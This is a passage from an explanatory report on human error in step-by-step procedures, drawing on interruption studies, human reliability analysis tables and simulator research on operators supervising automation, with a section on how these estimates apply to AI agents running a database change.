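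An error rate of 13.7% over 24 interruptions comes to roughly three errors per student, while 4% over 214 comes to between eight and nine, so the lower rate is not a reason to interrupt people more. But the difference in rates suggests that an interruption is more dangerous when interruptions are rare, and that UNRAVEL, which has an interruption every six steps, may understate the harm done by a single unexpected phone call.

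Practice at resuming a procedure after an interruption may help only at the step where people practised. *The benefits of practice with interruptions is step-specific* reports two studies with a system that doctors use to enter orders. Participants who repeatedly resumed at the same step made fewer and fewer errors there, but they did not get better at resuming in general. For the database team, this would favour rehearsing a return to the hold point before step 5 over a general course on coping with interruptions.

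### The supervisor's own sequence

In all these experiments the participants carried out the steps themselves, and most were students. The UNRAVEL results therefore cannot show whether supervisors remember a step they only watched as well as one they performed. Supervisors also have much less need to remember their place, because they can look up the current step in the executor's log.

But supervisors also follow procedures. At the hold point, an engineer might open the backup, compare its date with the time when writes stopped, count the records and then press the release button. The log lists only the executor's steps, so if another automated run needs approval partway through these checks, the engineer has to remember where they stopped, much as participants do in UNRAVEL. This will happen often to someone who supervises several runs, since each request for approval interrupts the work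 on another. A checklist that the engineer marks after each check would show where to resume.

The results apply more directly when the automation stops and a person has to finish by hand. That person must establish which step was completed last but has no memory of performing it, so a reliable log is more useful than a good memory.

Evidence from professionals is limited. Altmann and Hambrick report that UNRAVEL scores predicted how managers at a large American technology company rated software and network engineers for accuracy and attention to detail, while a standard reasoning test did not. The task therefore seems to measure something relevant outside the student population, although ratings are not error counts. In a pilot study by the same group, with 25 sleep-deprived people and 27 rested ones, lack of sleep affected errors that depend on higher-level processing, such as resuming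 at the wrong place, but not simple typing slips. This may matter to teams that schedule database changes for the middle of the night, when few customers are shopping.

### Steps that come after the goal

Some steps are easy to forget even without an interruption. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, studied postcompletion errors, in which a person reaches the main goal but forgets a remaining step. A typical example is taking cash from a machine and leaving the bank card behind. People who do this know that they should take the card.

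Byrne and Bovair used a computer game in which players switch on a tracking device, destroy an enemy ship and must then switch the device off. Some players also had to remember letters while they played. Players with a large working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) and no letters to remember left the device on about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with a small working memory who also had to remember letters. These two groups differed in both working memory and memory load, and the two groups in between, which had only one of these disadvantages, did not differ significantly from each other. Byrne and Bovair suggest that a heavy load makes people forget the last step once the main goal is complete.

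Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, tested how interruptions affect such a step. In their first experiment, 35 students operated a simulated doughnut machine. After reading the report on the finished batch, they had to click a button to clean the machine before turning to a second computer for the next order. On some trials they were interrupted by 75 seconds of mental arithmetic. They forgot the cleaning significantly more often when the arithmetic came just before it than when it came anywhere else. According to the memory account, finishing the report normally prompts the cleaning, and the interruption removes the prompt.

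Step 8 of the database change, "restore the alerts", is such a step. By then the tables have their new structure, the data check has passed and customers are ordering again. If the automation has stopped at step 6 and an engineer is completing the change by hand, a message from a colleague at this point saying "the shop is back, thanks!" could easily make the engineer forget the alerts. Botvinick and Bylsma found that distractions in the middle of a subtask led to more errors, so it is generally sensible to interrupt people between subtasks. The gap between reopening the shop and restoring the alerts is an exception.

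Li and colleagues also summarise two later experiments with the tracking game that help in choosing a remedy. Chung and Byrne found that a visual cue eliminated the error if it appeared just before the last step, while a fixed cue that appeared earlier had no reliable effect. Byrne and Davis tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining. Errors declined in every group over the sessions, but none of these measures improved on practice alone. Only a redesign that made players switch off the device before they could complete the task removed the error completely.

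Adding "Remember to restore the alerts" in bold at the top of the database procedure therefore looks like a weak remedy, as does another training session for an engineer who forgot. A prompt that appears when writes resume would be better. Better still, the team could restore the alerts before reopening the shop. That might set off some alerts because no orders were arriving. In that case, the command that allows writes could also restore the alerts, so engineers wouldn't have to remember a separate step.

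### When a familiar order changes

People following a revised procedure must replace a step order they know with a new one. The memory account suggests that the old links between steps persist after the revision, so when people's attention is elsewhere, they may still perform the step that used to come next. This is an inference from the model, because the UNRAVEL experiments never changed the order. A task whose order follows the spelling of a word would also be poorly suited to testing such a change.

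How strongly an old step order should influence people depends on how they store routines. Botvinick and Plaut propose that people learn which steps tend to occur together, without separate representations of each goal and action. The rival theory is that people store goals and actions as distinct parts of a hierarchy, so they can exchange one part and keep the rest. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis with two experiments on the question, favours the hierarchical theory. Its participants adapted a routine to changed circumstances quite readily, and what they did next did not depend only on how often steps had occurred together.

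This is evidence against the idea that people inevitably fall back on the old version. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who has run the old version for years, and pilots do sometimes revert to the procedure of another aircraft. Neither the thesis nor the UNRAVEL work establishes how long a team should treat a revision as risky, or how often experienced staff will revert during that time. The cue experiments suggest putting the notice of a change at the changed step, rather than only in an email the week before. But those experiments concerned forgotten final steps, so applying them to changed steps is also an extrapolation.

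Habit also explains only part of the problem with changed instructions. At SOHO the new version was faulty, so retraining people in it would not have helped. When a program carries out the steps, habit can still mislead its supervisor, who may check the run against the old version from memory. An engineer who remembers last year's procedure will see nothing wrong when the executor backs up only one of the shop's two databases.

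### How procedural skill fades

Bainbridge argued that skills fade in people who only monitor. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found that after more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. Supervisors do mostly cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so their skills may be especially prone to decay.

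*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on a much larger collection of 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on procedural skills with some physical component. It estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they gained after about 13 months.

If training had raised an engineer from 60% correct to 90%, losing half of the gain would leave 75%. After six months away from the task, people retain more of the speed they gained than of the accuracy. This difference may matter more for supervision than the size of the loss, because an engineer who restores a backup by hand for the first time since spring may look more competent than they are. An annual refresher would come rather late to maintain accuracy, at least for an engineer whose skill fades at the average rate.

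Teams can use these figures to decide when to hold a refresher, but not to predict how much of the lost skill it will restore. According to the review, researchers should also separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. An engineer who fails to restore a backup at the first attempt but succeeds at the third has shown that the skill comes back quickly, but in a real incident the first attempt could overwrite the only good copy. Teams should therefore record the first attempt separately in their own drills.

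Occasional practice between training sessions may slow the loss of skill, since the review lists opportunities to perform as one possible influence on its rate. A database team could have its engineers restore a backup by hand on a spare machine every few months. That would maintain their skill at restoring backups but give them little practice in noticing that an automated run has gone wrong. For that, they would need training in which the automation itself fails.

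## Estimating how often a procedure will fail

Accident reports don't include the number of successful runs, and error rates from laboratory tasks predict workplace error rates poorly. Engineers often have to decide which steps should get a second check before anyone has run the procedure, so they still need an estimate of how often it will fail. Human reliability analysis is meant to provide one. The analyst breaks the procedure into steps, lists the plausible errors at each one, assigns each error a probability, adjusts the probabilities for the working conditions and then combines them.

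Many of the classic figures come from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. A companion guide from the NRC works through examples with the handbook's tables. It uses these values for a person who leaves out a step:

| How the person works | Probability of omitting a given step |
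|---|---|
| Long procedure (more than ten steps), ticking off each step | 0.003 |
| Short procedure, no ticking off | 0.003 |
| Long procedure, no ticking off | 0.01 |
| Written procedure available but not used | 0.05 |

One of the guide's examples is the monthly test of an emergency diesel generator. Afterwards the operator must set the generator back to automatic start, or it will not start when the plant needs it. The operator can forget this in three ways:

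1. They ignore the written procedure (0.05) and forget the step (0.05), which gives 0.0025.
2. They use the procedure (0.95) but don't tick off steps properly (0.5), and forget the step (0.01), which gives about 0.0048.
3. They use the procedure (0.95), tick off steps properly (0.5) and still forget (0.003), which gives about 0.0014.

The total is about 0.009, or roughly one test in 115. Five-sixths of it comes from operators who ignore the procedure or tick it off carelessly. The 0.5 for careless ticking is a default for analysts who don't know how people at the plant use their checklists, so finding that out would improve the estimate more than refining the 0.003.

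The guide applies the same omission probability whatever the step involves. The experiments on postcompletion errors suggest that this is too simple, because people are more likely to forget a step that comes after the task has achieved its purpose, as resetting the generator does after the test.

### Eight steps and a checker

Suppose an engineer carries out the database change by hand, without ticking off the steps. The procedure is short, at eight steps, so the chance of omitting any given step is 0.003. If omitting one step does not change the chance of omitting another, the chance of completing all eight is 0.997⁸, or about 0.976. The engineer therefore omits at least one step in about 2.4% of runs.

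The handbook's values are medians with wide uncertainty ranges. The range for 0.003 is 0.001 to 0.01, which would put the share of runs with an omission between 0.8% and 7.7%. Omissions also become much more likely as procedures get longer. A person working through 60 sub-steps, about as many as in the Nordic turbine procedure, would omit at least one in about 17% of runs, even when ticking them off.

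These figures cover only omissions. The NRC guide gives separate probabilities for other errors, such as 0.003 for choosing the wrong switch from a group of similar-looking ones. In its pump test example, the probability of failing to restore the system is about 0.01 when the controls are clear and only three omissions matter. With controls that are easy to confuse and a valve that sticks, there are ten possible errors and the probability rises to about 0.03.

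If a second engineer checks the database change and, working independently, would miss one omission in ten, the share of runs with an uncaught omission falls from 2.4% to 0.24%. But a checker who trusts a colleague, or reads the colleague's log, is not working independently. The handbook has five levels of dependence. At the high level, the chance that the second person also fails is (1 + p)/2, where p is their chance of failing when they work independently. One way to read the formula is that the checker goes along with the first person half the time and checks independently the other half. The checker goes along one time in 20 at the low level and one time in seven at the moderate level.

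| Dependence | Share of omissions the checker misses | Runs with an uncaught omission |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.24% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.34% |
| Moderate | 23% | 0.54% |
| High | 55% | 1.3% |
| Complete | 100% | 2.4% |

Under high dependence, a more careful checker hardly helps. Even one who would catch every omission when working independently still misses half of them, which leaves an omission in 1.2% of runs.

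If each new checker misses 55% of the omissions the others left, it takes four checkers to do slightly better than a single independent one. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the omissions that get past three people are likely to be the hardest to see.

Two checkers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same omissions, because some omissions are hard for both to see. Suppose that 90% of omissions are obvious and a checker misses only 2% of them, while the other 10% are obscure and a checker misses 82% of them. Each checker then misses 10% of all omissions. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same omission 1% of the time. Instead, both miss it almost 7% of the time, and nearly all of these shared misses are obscure omissions. A second checker who uses a different method, such as loading the backup rather than reading about it, may find different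 omissions hard to see.

Analysts have to judge the level of dependence from how people work. In one of the guide's examples, two operators share a control room during an emergency, and one is on the telephone directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant. The guide assigns high dependence because the operator on the telephone will mostly rely on the other to work the panels correctly. It gives no credit for a supervisor who signs the form after a test, because the signature shows only that the operator signed too.

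The guide estimates that if a supervisor tells a second operator to go and look at the diesel generator's switch, the chance that it stays in the wrong position falls by a factor of 17. Most of the remaining risk comes from a 0.05 chance that the second operator sees a wrongly set switch as correct because they expect it to be. The guide warns that a checker does not usually reduce the risk this much.

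How long an error lasts also matters. If nobody looks at the generator until the next monthly test, a 0.009 chance of leaving it in the wrong mode means it is unavailable 0.9% of the time on average. An inspection halfway through the month, with a 0.05 chance of missing the error, cuts this to about 0.5%. The database team could limit the harm from a forgotten step 8 by having someone confirm the next morning that the alerts are on.

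### Stress, revisions and inexperience

The handbook's basic values apply to normal conditions. For step-by-step tasks under moderately high stress, the NRC guide doubles these values for experienced people and quadruples them for novices. At the same stress level, it multiplies them by five for experienced people who have to monitor several things or make decisions as they go. A supervisor who takes over a failed run is closer to this last case than to someone following set steps.

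Inexperience can do more harm by slowing an operator down than by causing wrong actions. In the guide's example of a power failure, an operator must start work on a set of valves within five minutes. The probability of choosing a wrong valve is 0.002 for an experienced operator and 0.004 for a novice, but control room staff would notice either error and the operator could correct it. The experienced operator starts in the control room and reaches the valves in 4.5 minutes. The novice starts in another office and takes 9.5 minutes, which is too late to prevent damage. Inexperience explains only part of this difference, because the two start in different places.

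The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) allows for many more conditions. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe nine general types of task, each with a basic error probability, and 38 conditions that raise it. Every condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies:

adjusted probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

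When several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by one such bracket for each. Unfamiliarity with a task has a multiplier of 17, the largest that Bell and Williams mention, and time pressure has one of about 11. If the basic probability is 0.003 and the analyst decides that unfamiliarity applies at a quarter of its full effect, the bracket equals 5 and the adjusted probability is 0.015.

Commonly reproduced versions of HEART's original list give a multiplier of 3 for an inexperienced operator and 6 for having to unlearn one technique and apply another based on an opposing approach. Neither is among the six that Bell and Williams revised. For an engineer who has run the old version of the procedure for years, an analyst might apply half of the unlearning factor's effect to the revised step 3, which now backs up two databases. The chance of an error at that step is then 0.0105, and the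 chance of at least one error in the whole run is 3.1%. A newcomer has nothing to unlearn, and the full multiplier for inexperience gives a slightly lower chance of error at step 3, 0.009. But because the newcomer is inexperienced at every step, the chance of at least one error in the whole run rises to 7%.

The value of one half is a guess, and a generous one, since backing up a second database is hardly an opposing approach. With a value of one fifth, the veteran's probability of error at step 3 would be 0.006, and with the full value it would be 0.018, so two competent analysts could easily differ by a factor of three.

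Neither calculation covers a faulty revision to the procedure. At SOHO, the executor ran every command in A_CONFIG_N correctly, so its chance of omitting a step was irrelevant. The analyst would need the probability that a team writes a faulty sequence and nobody catches it before use. That failure affects every run that uses the faulty part, so the analyst cannot treat those runs as independent.

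Some of HEART's other multipliers depend on when and where a team works. Bell and Williams added a factor of up to 4 for distraction, broadly in line with the UNRAVEL results, and a factor of 2.4 for the difference between the best time of day, around 4 p.m., and the worst, around 3 a.m. Losing a night's sleep adds roughly another 20%. A team that changes its database at 3 a.m. therefore accepts a substantially higher error rate.

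### Expert judgement and newer data

The decimals make these estimates look more exact than they are. In one worked example, the NRC guide assigns 0.001 to an easy adjustment under stress and calls the value "somewhat arbitrary". It also says there are no fixed rules for choosing a level of dependence. Analysts also adjust what operators tell them. In the power failure example, the operators thought a novice would reach the valves about as quickly as an experienced colleague. The guide treats this as too optimistic because the operators did not allow for hesitation, and doubles their estimate of the travel time.

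HEART rests partly on published experiments, but interpreting them also takes judgement. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers and abstracts to check the multipliers, and found only 180 papers that met their criteria, which included usable error data and at least ten participants per condition. They used expert judgement to deal with outliers and to estimate the worst case for each condition. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions and multipliers, some because new evidence supported them and others only because they found nothing to challenge them. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3 based on a few studies, and called for more research. The review was not independent, because Williams invented HEART.

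I trust these methods more for comparing two designs than for predicting how often either will fail. If the same analyst uses the same table for both, an error in the basic probability affects both estimates and partly cancels out in the comparison. For example, an independent check is better than a dependent one whether the true omission rate is 0.001 or 0.01.

Regulators have tried for decades to base failure estimates on records instead of judgement. *Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA)* (Hallbert, Whaley et al., 2007) sets out how to code human performance in events at nuclear plants. Simulator training can supply the count of successes that event reports lack, because an instructor can record every task a crew attempts. The American SACADA and Korean HuREX programmes are based on this idea. However, crews in training know that something is about to go wrong, so their error rates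 may understate how often crews err on a quiet night shift. More recent NRC tables of human error data also cover combined conditions, dependence between tasks and recovery from errors.

Data from paper-based control rooms may not apply to digital ones. *Dynamic Human Error Simulation of Work as Done* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer-based procedure with a button that takes the operator directly to the correct next step. The button prevents the operator from turning to the wrong step, as can happen with paper, so an analyst who kept the old probability would count an error that can no longer occur. But the button may add to the out-of-the-loop problem, for which the old tables contain no figure.

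Ulrich and colleagues are developing software called HUNTER, which runs a virtual operator through a procedure many times on a simulated plant. The virtual operator fails by making a random error or by running out of time. Omissions are fairly easy to simulate because they need only a probability of missing each step. Wrong actions are much harder because a person might do any number of things instead. To narrow the possibilities, the team examined logs from students who had operated a simplified plant with a computer-based procedure. The usual categories, omission and wrong action, did not fit the logs well. Students also took steps out of order, and some added or left out actions in ways that made sense given the plant's state. Counting every departure from the procedure as an error would have overstated how often they failed.

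The same logs contained evidence that one error makes another more likely, but there were too few data to establish how. Ulrich and colleagues also think existing methods may not be adequate for people who oversee highly automated reactors. The handbook's values are for a person who carries out steps or checks a colleague's work. That task is rather different from watching a program do fifty steps correctly and having to notice that the fifty-first is wrong. In a simulator study that Fernandes and colleagues summarise, operators double-checked every step that a computerized procedure had evaluated but still sometimes missed its wrong indications.

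### Whether the arithmetic holds for AI agents

An AI agent can also skip steps, but putting its error rate in place of the 0.003 may give the wrong answer, because the calculation behind the 2.4% works only if errors at different steps are unrelated. An agent that misreads the procedure at the start may go wrong at several steps for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the agent gets all eight steps right or all eight wrong, an error rate of 0.003 per step means that only 0.3% of runs contain an error. But those runs would be very bad, because the agent would also fail at steps 4 and 6, which exist to catch damage.

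Correlation between runs is probably the greater concern. If a thousand engineers at a thousand shops each make the database change once, a failure rate of 2.4% means about 24 scattered failures. A thousand runs by the same AI model could have the same average rate, but the model might handle nearly every shop's procedure correctly and fail almost every time on the few that contain a phrase it misreads. A conventional program is the extreme case, since it leaves out the same command on every run. An agent's output usually varies somewhat between runs, so agents fall between the program and the engineers.

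Two hundred successful changes at one shop are decent evidence that the next change there will succeed if nothing differs, but weak evidence about a revised procedure or a new version of the model, either of which could introduce an error that recurs on every run. Because such an error recurs, a team can find it by rehearsing the procedure a few times on a spare machine.

The dependence formula is also a reason for caution when one copy of a model checks another's work. A second copy that reads the first copy's trace has the same blind spots and relies on the same possibly misleading account of events, so it would be rash to treat it as an independent checker and claim the 0.24%. The 1.3% for high dependence is a more cautious starting point, but the handbook's levels describe people, and the true figure for two copies could be higher or lower. A short conventional program that loads the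 backup and counts the records can more reasonably be treated as independent, because it relies on neither the model nor its report.

The calculation also has to account for recovery from errors. The NRC guide treats anything that lets a person notice and correct an error as a recovery factor. In its example of a leak in a reactor's cooling system, including one alarm lowers the estimated chance of failure from about 8.2% to 7.3%. Agents also get such cues. An agent that skips the backup in step 3 may receive an error message when it tries to load the backup in step 4, then go back and make one. The skipped step then only causes a delay, provided that writes are still off. If the agent skips both steps 3 and 4, it gets no message before it alters the tables. A single error rate for all eight steps doesn't reflect this difference, so a team should estimate the errors that the agent can still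 correct separately from those that remain after step 5.

Tests that score only the final result count a run as a success even if the agent made errors and recovered from them, and converting their scores into a rate per step can mislead. If errors were unrelated, an agent that completes 90% of eight-step procedures would fail at about 1.3% of steps and complete only about 45% of 60-step procedures. The true completion rate for the 60-step procedures could be higher if the agent's failures cluster in a few runs, or lower if it loses track of long procedures.

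There is even less reason to apply HEART's multipliers to agents. An agent does not get sleepy at 3 a.m., and the factor of 17 for unfamiliarity describes people. Agents may well do worse on unfamiliar or recently revised procedures, but a team can measure that directly by running last year's version and this year's version a hundred times each on copies of the database and counting the errors at every step. This would be impractical with engineers.

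## Simulator studies of operators supervising procedures

Researchers have used simulators to study how operators, pilots and students behave when a system carries out the steps, which the reliability handbook's figures do not cover. In a simulator, everyone can face the same procedure and the same fault. Most of these studies measure workload, speed and awareness. Far fewer count errors, so a design can do well in them even if nobody knows whether its supervisors would catch a mistake.

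### Supervising a procedure that works

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck et al., 2025) compared operation by consent with operation by exception. Students with no operating experience supervised an emergency procedure on a simulated reactor under both arrangements. They rated their overall workload as low, at 22 out of 100 under consent and 25 under exception, a difference that was not significant. Under exception, they rated time pressure higher, at an average of 28 compared with 19, but they reacted about a fifth faster to a second task and were no less accurate.

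Both results may arise because a supervisor who no longer approves each block of steps has more time for other work but has to keep up with the system's pace. The students may have reacted faster because they had attention to spare or because they were giving the procedure less attention. Schreck and colleagues measured workload and trust but not missed errors, so their results fit either explanation.

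They also compared the consent condition with an earlier experiment in which students worked through similar steps without automation. Workload in that experiment was 31 points. But those students worked in crews of three, and by far the largest difference was in the effort of listening to speech, which the crews rated at 70 points and the students working alone rated at 10. Much of the apparent benefit of automation may therefore have come from not having to talk with a crew. In a real control room, talking also lets a second person hear and check each step.

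Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, tested the three types in the IEEE 1786 standard: plain text (Type 1), text with live plant data (Type 2), and text with live plant data and built-in plant controls (Type 3). The 27 participants, mostly interns at a US national laboratory, each used one type. They started up a simplified simulated reactor three times and dealt with a loss of cooling water to its steam generators three times.

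| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, out of 10 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Situation awareness score | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Revenue per start-up run | $35,000 | $124,000 | $86,000 |
| Liking for the procedure, out of 10 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 8.4 |

Type 1 caused a significantly higher workload than the other two, and Type 2 users earned significantly more than Type 1 users during start-up. Type 2 users were also more aware of the plant's state than Type 3 users during start-up, and the reactor shut down least often in their runs. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot". Type 3 users reported the lightest workload and liked their procedure as much as anyone, so a team that chose a design by asking users would probably have missed the problem with Type 3.

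The evidence for an optimum is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Hall and colleagues analysed about 150 runs as if each came from a different person, although every participant contributed several. Two or three people who struggled throughout could have produced much of the difference between groups of eight to ten. Hall and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, had airline pilots test a checklist that operates cockpit switches itself. The pilot starts it with a button and can stop it at any time. The pilot still performs steps that both pilots must normally confirm aloud, steps that use a guarded switch, and steps that can't be reversed in flight. Under the same rule, the system in the database change could silence the alerts and make the backup, but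 an engineer would have to start the change to the tables.

Linskens and colleagues analysed results from twelve of the fourteen pilots who took part. Six used the automated checklist, and six used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, which requires the pilot to make every switch movement. Each pilot handled an electrical failure and a hydraulic leak. The median time spent on checklists was 501 seconds with the automated checklist and 729 with the copy for the electrical failure, and 187 and 322 seconds for the leak. Pilots using the automated checklist also chose an airport about twice as fast. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

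Linskens and colleagues report these time differences as significant, but their figures correspond to one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because they had predicted faster times. In a two-sided test, the differences in checklist time would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level. The pilots with the automated checklist were also younger and less experienced, averaging 35 years of age and 6,800 flying hours, while the others averaged 44 years and 10,150 hours. The saving is still plausible, because the system needed only half a second per switch.

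The automated checklist showed a progress bar instead of the steps it was carrying out, although pilots could open the full list. Every pilot who used it wanted more feedback about what it had done. Their awareness scores were somewhat lower than the other group's in both scenarios, but with six people per group, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The pilots did not use the time they saved to consider something the checklist left out. The checklist for the electrical failure called for landing at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest airport offered only a satellite-guided approach, which some of their airlines did not allow with that failure. None of the twelve pilots, with or without automation, considered whether the approach was still permitted, and nine diverted to that airport.

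Linskens and colleagues did not score accuracy, because both checklists register completion only when every step is correct. That is reasonable while the checklist works, but a faulty sensor can make it register a step as complete when the switch is in the wrong position, and a supervisor who relies on the same display will not know.

### When the display is wrong

*Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot study at a nuclear training simulator of three such failures, in which the system evaluated steps wrongly, lost its place in the procedure, or stopped working. A total failure is obvious, and the crew can fetch the paper version, but the other two are harder to notice. In the database change, a wrong evaluation would put a green tick beside "test the backup" when the backup does not load. A place-keeping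 fault could move the engineer from step 3 to step 5.

Supervisors normally use the display to see which step the procedure has reached and whether anything is wrong, so they have little reason to track the steps themselves. After an hour of relying on the display, they have no memory of the steps to compare with it, whereas someone working from paper might remember that they never tested the backup.

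*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), a NASA study of a related problem, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. In the manual electronic version, a pilot touched each item to acknowledge it, and the system then checked the item with its sensors. The automatic version marked completed items without waiting for the pilot. Twelve two-pilot crews from one airline flew the same four-leg trip, with four crews using each checklist. Degani and Palmer concluded that fully redundant monitoring, in which the system also checks what the pilots are supposed to check, has a potential drawback.

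The last flight suggested a possible drawback of electronic checklists. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), a later analysis of the same flights, reports that the simulated aircraft hit birds soon after take-off. An engine fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out. Both engines lost power, but the right one produced very little thrust. Shutting down the left engine was an error because it left the crew with the weaker one. One of the four crews using a paper checklist made this error, compared with five of the eight using an electronic checklist. All twelve crews landed safely.

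Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, thought that the electronic checklists encouraged crews to rely on the checklist's indication of the system's state instead of looking at the system itself. They warned that making a procedure more automatic discourages crews from gathering information, and said the same of performing steps from memory. Segal adds that the crews who kept both engines running discussed more information about the aircraft's state.

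Twelve crews are too few to establish the effect. Six of them shut down the left engine. If the type of checklist made no difference, a gap this large between the paper and electronic groups would still occur by chance more than half the time. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit rated the crews with the automatic checklist highest for communication and decision-making, with an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the manual electronic version and 3.9 for paper. The shutdown count combines the two electronic designs, so most of the errors may have come from crews with the manual one.

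An experiment with a simpler task provides stronger evidence of this kind of over-reliance. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

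Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice on an average of 3.92 of six occasions, although the correct reading was on the screen. On average, they thought the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was right 94% of the time, so their errors did not come from blind faith. People can apparently doubt an aid and still rely on it to notice events.

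Students with the aid nevertheless gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. The aid prevented about 11 errors on the ordinary events and added about six on the events it got wrong, so it was worth having unless the added errors were nearly twice as harmful as the prevented ones. That condition is especially important for a procedure with an irreversible step, where accepting six unreadable backups would do more harm than avoiding eleven mistyped commands would do good.

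Skitka's task was monitoring, so it had no steps to skip or do out of order. The students' behaviour is probably still relevant to the hold point before step 5, where the engineer also has an automated message on one part of the screen and the evidence on another.

### Training people on automation that fails

Skitka's warning that the aid could be wrong didn't protect the students. A stronger measure is to let people experience failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 participants who diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the diagnostic aid fail in training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnosis. But the training was not enough to prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

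This is partly because people can check more and still miss the fault. An engineer who opens the backup and reads its date has checked more than one who only reads "test passed", but if the date is right and half the records are missing, both will release the hold point. Failure training can make people check more, but they also need to know which evidence would reveal the fault.

The type of failure people experience in training also affects how they respond to the automation later. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on a simulated plant and tested them a week later. In training, the automation worked perfectly for one group, missed faults for another and misdiagnosed them for a third. People who had trained with missed faults were especially prone to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. They may have learned that the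 system only failed by missing faults, and so trusted its diagnosis when it did report one.

A database team that rehearses only a crashed run would therefore prepare its engineers for the easiest case. It would do better to vary the fault. In one exercise, the system could report that an unreadable backup passed its test, and in another it could mark the test complete without running it. Some exercises should have no fault, since an engineer who expects one every time learns little about staying alert.

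### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Skitka's results fit a more general claim that the more of a task automation takes over, the better people and machines perform together while it works, and the worse people cope when it fails. The main support for this claim is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Within each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems by how much they automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking, using a correlation that runs from −1, where every increase in automation lowers the measure, to 1, where every increase raises it.

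The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with performance in normal running, −0.34 with performance when people had to take over after a failure, and −0.29 with situation awareness. Workload tended to fall with more automation (−0.24), but this result narrowly missed significance. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

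That boundary is lower than Choi and Kim's turning point between Levels 3 and 4. This evidence suggests that the drawbacks could begin at Level 3, where the system only recommends actions. An engineer who types the command to alter the tables because the screen recommends it may give it no more thought than one who presses "Execute".

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the evidence comes mostly from students doing tasks they had learned in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. In those four, routine performance with more automation was better for airline pilots, worse for military personnel who planned drone routes, and not significantly different in the other two experiments. They also report an experiment in which licensed reactor operators worked with four levels of procedure automation in a full-scale simulator. Routine performance and workload did not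 change significantly. Awareness rose with automation, and the effect was large.

The rise in awareness contradicts the general claim. Professionals who no longer have to work through each step may use the time to look at the rest of the plant, and they understand it well enough to benefit from doing so. Students with a few hours' training may not know where to look. If so, automation helps awareness only as long as supervisors keep the knowledge they gained by running the plant themselves.

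However, Jamieson and Skraaning have very little data on how well people perform after automation fails, which is the question that matters most for supervision. Only one of the four earlier experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured this, and it found no significant difference between degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's table gives no such measure for their own experiment. The method also records a zero whenever a difference is not significant, so a small experiment can contribute a zero even if a real difference exists. The professional studies are therefore good evidence that the benefits of automation vary between workplaces, but they hardly test whether more automation makes failures worse.

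Researchers still disagree about the trade-off. Wickens (2017) defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argued that adjusting the model could answer some of its critics. Johnson (2025) still describes the trade-off as clear. Jamieson and Skraaning think the fault may lie in the idea of a single degree of automation. They cite a report to the US aviation regulator on airlines that adopted fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations.

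A team choosing a design now would be unwise to rely on either side. It can expect some loss of performance after a failure, since the laboratory evidence points that way and nothing from professionals firmly contradicts it. But the loss is unlikely to be the same size as in a student experiment, so the team should make its own system fail in front of its own operators and measure how long they take to notice and recover.

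### When following the procedure does harm

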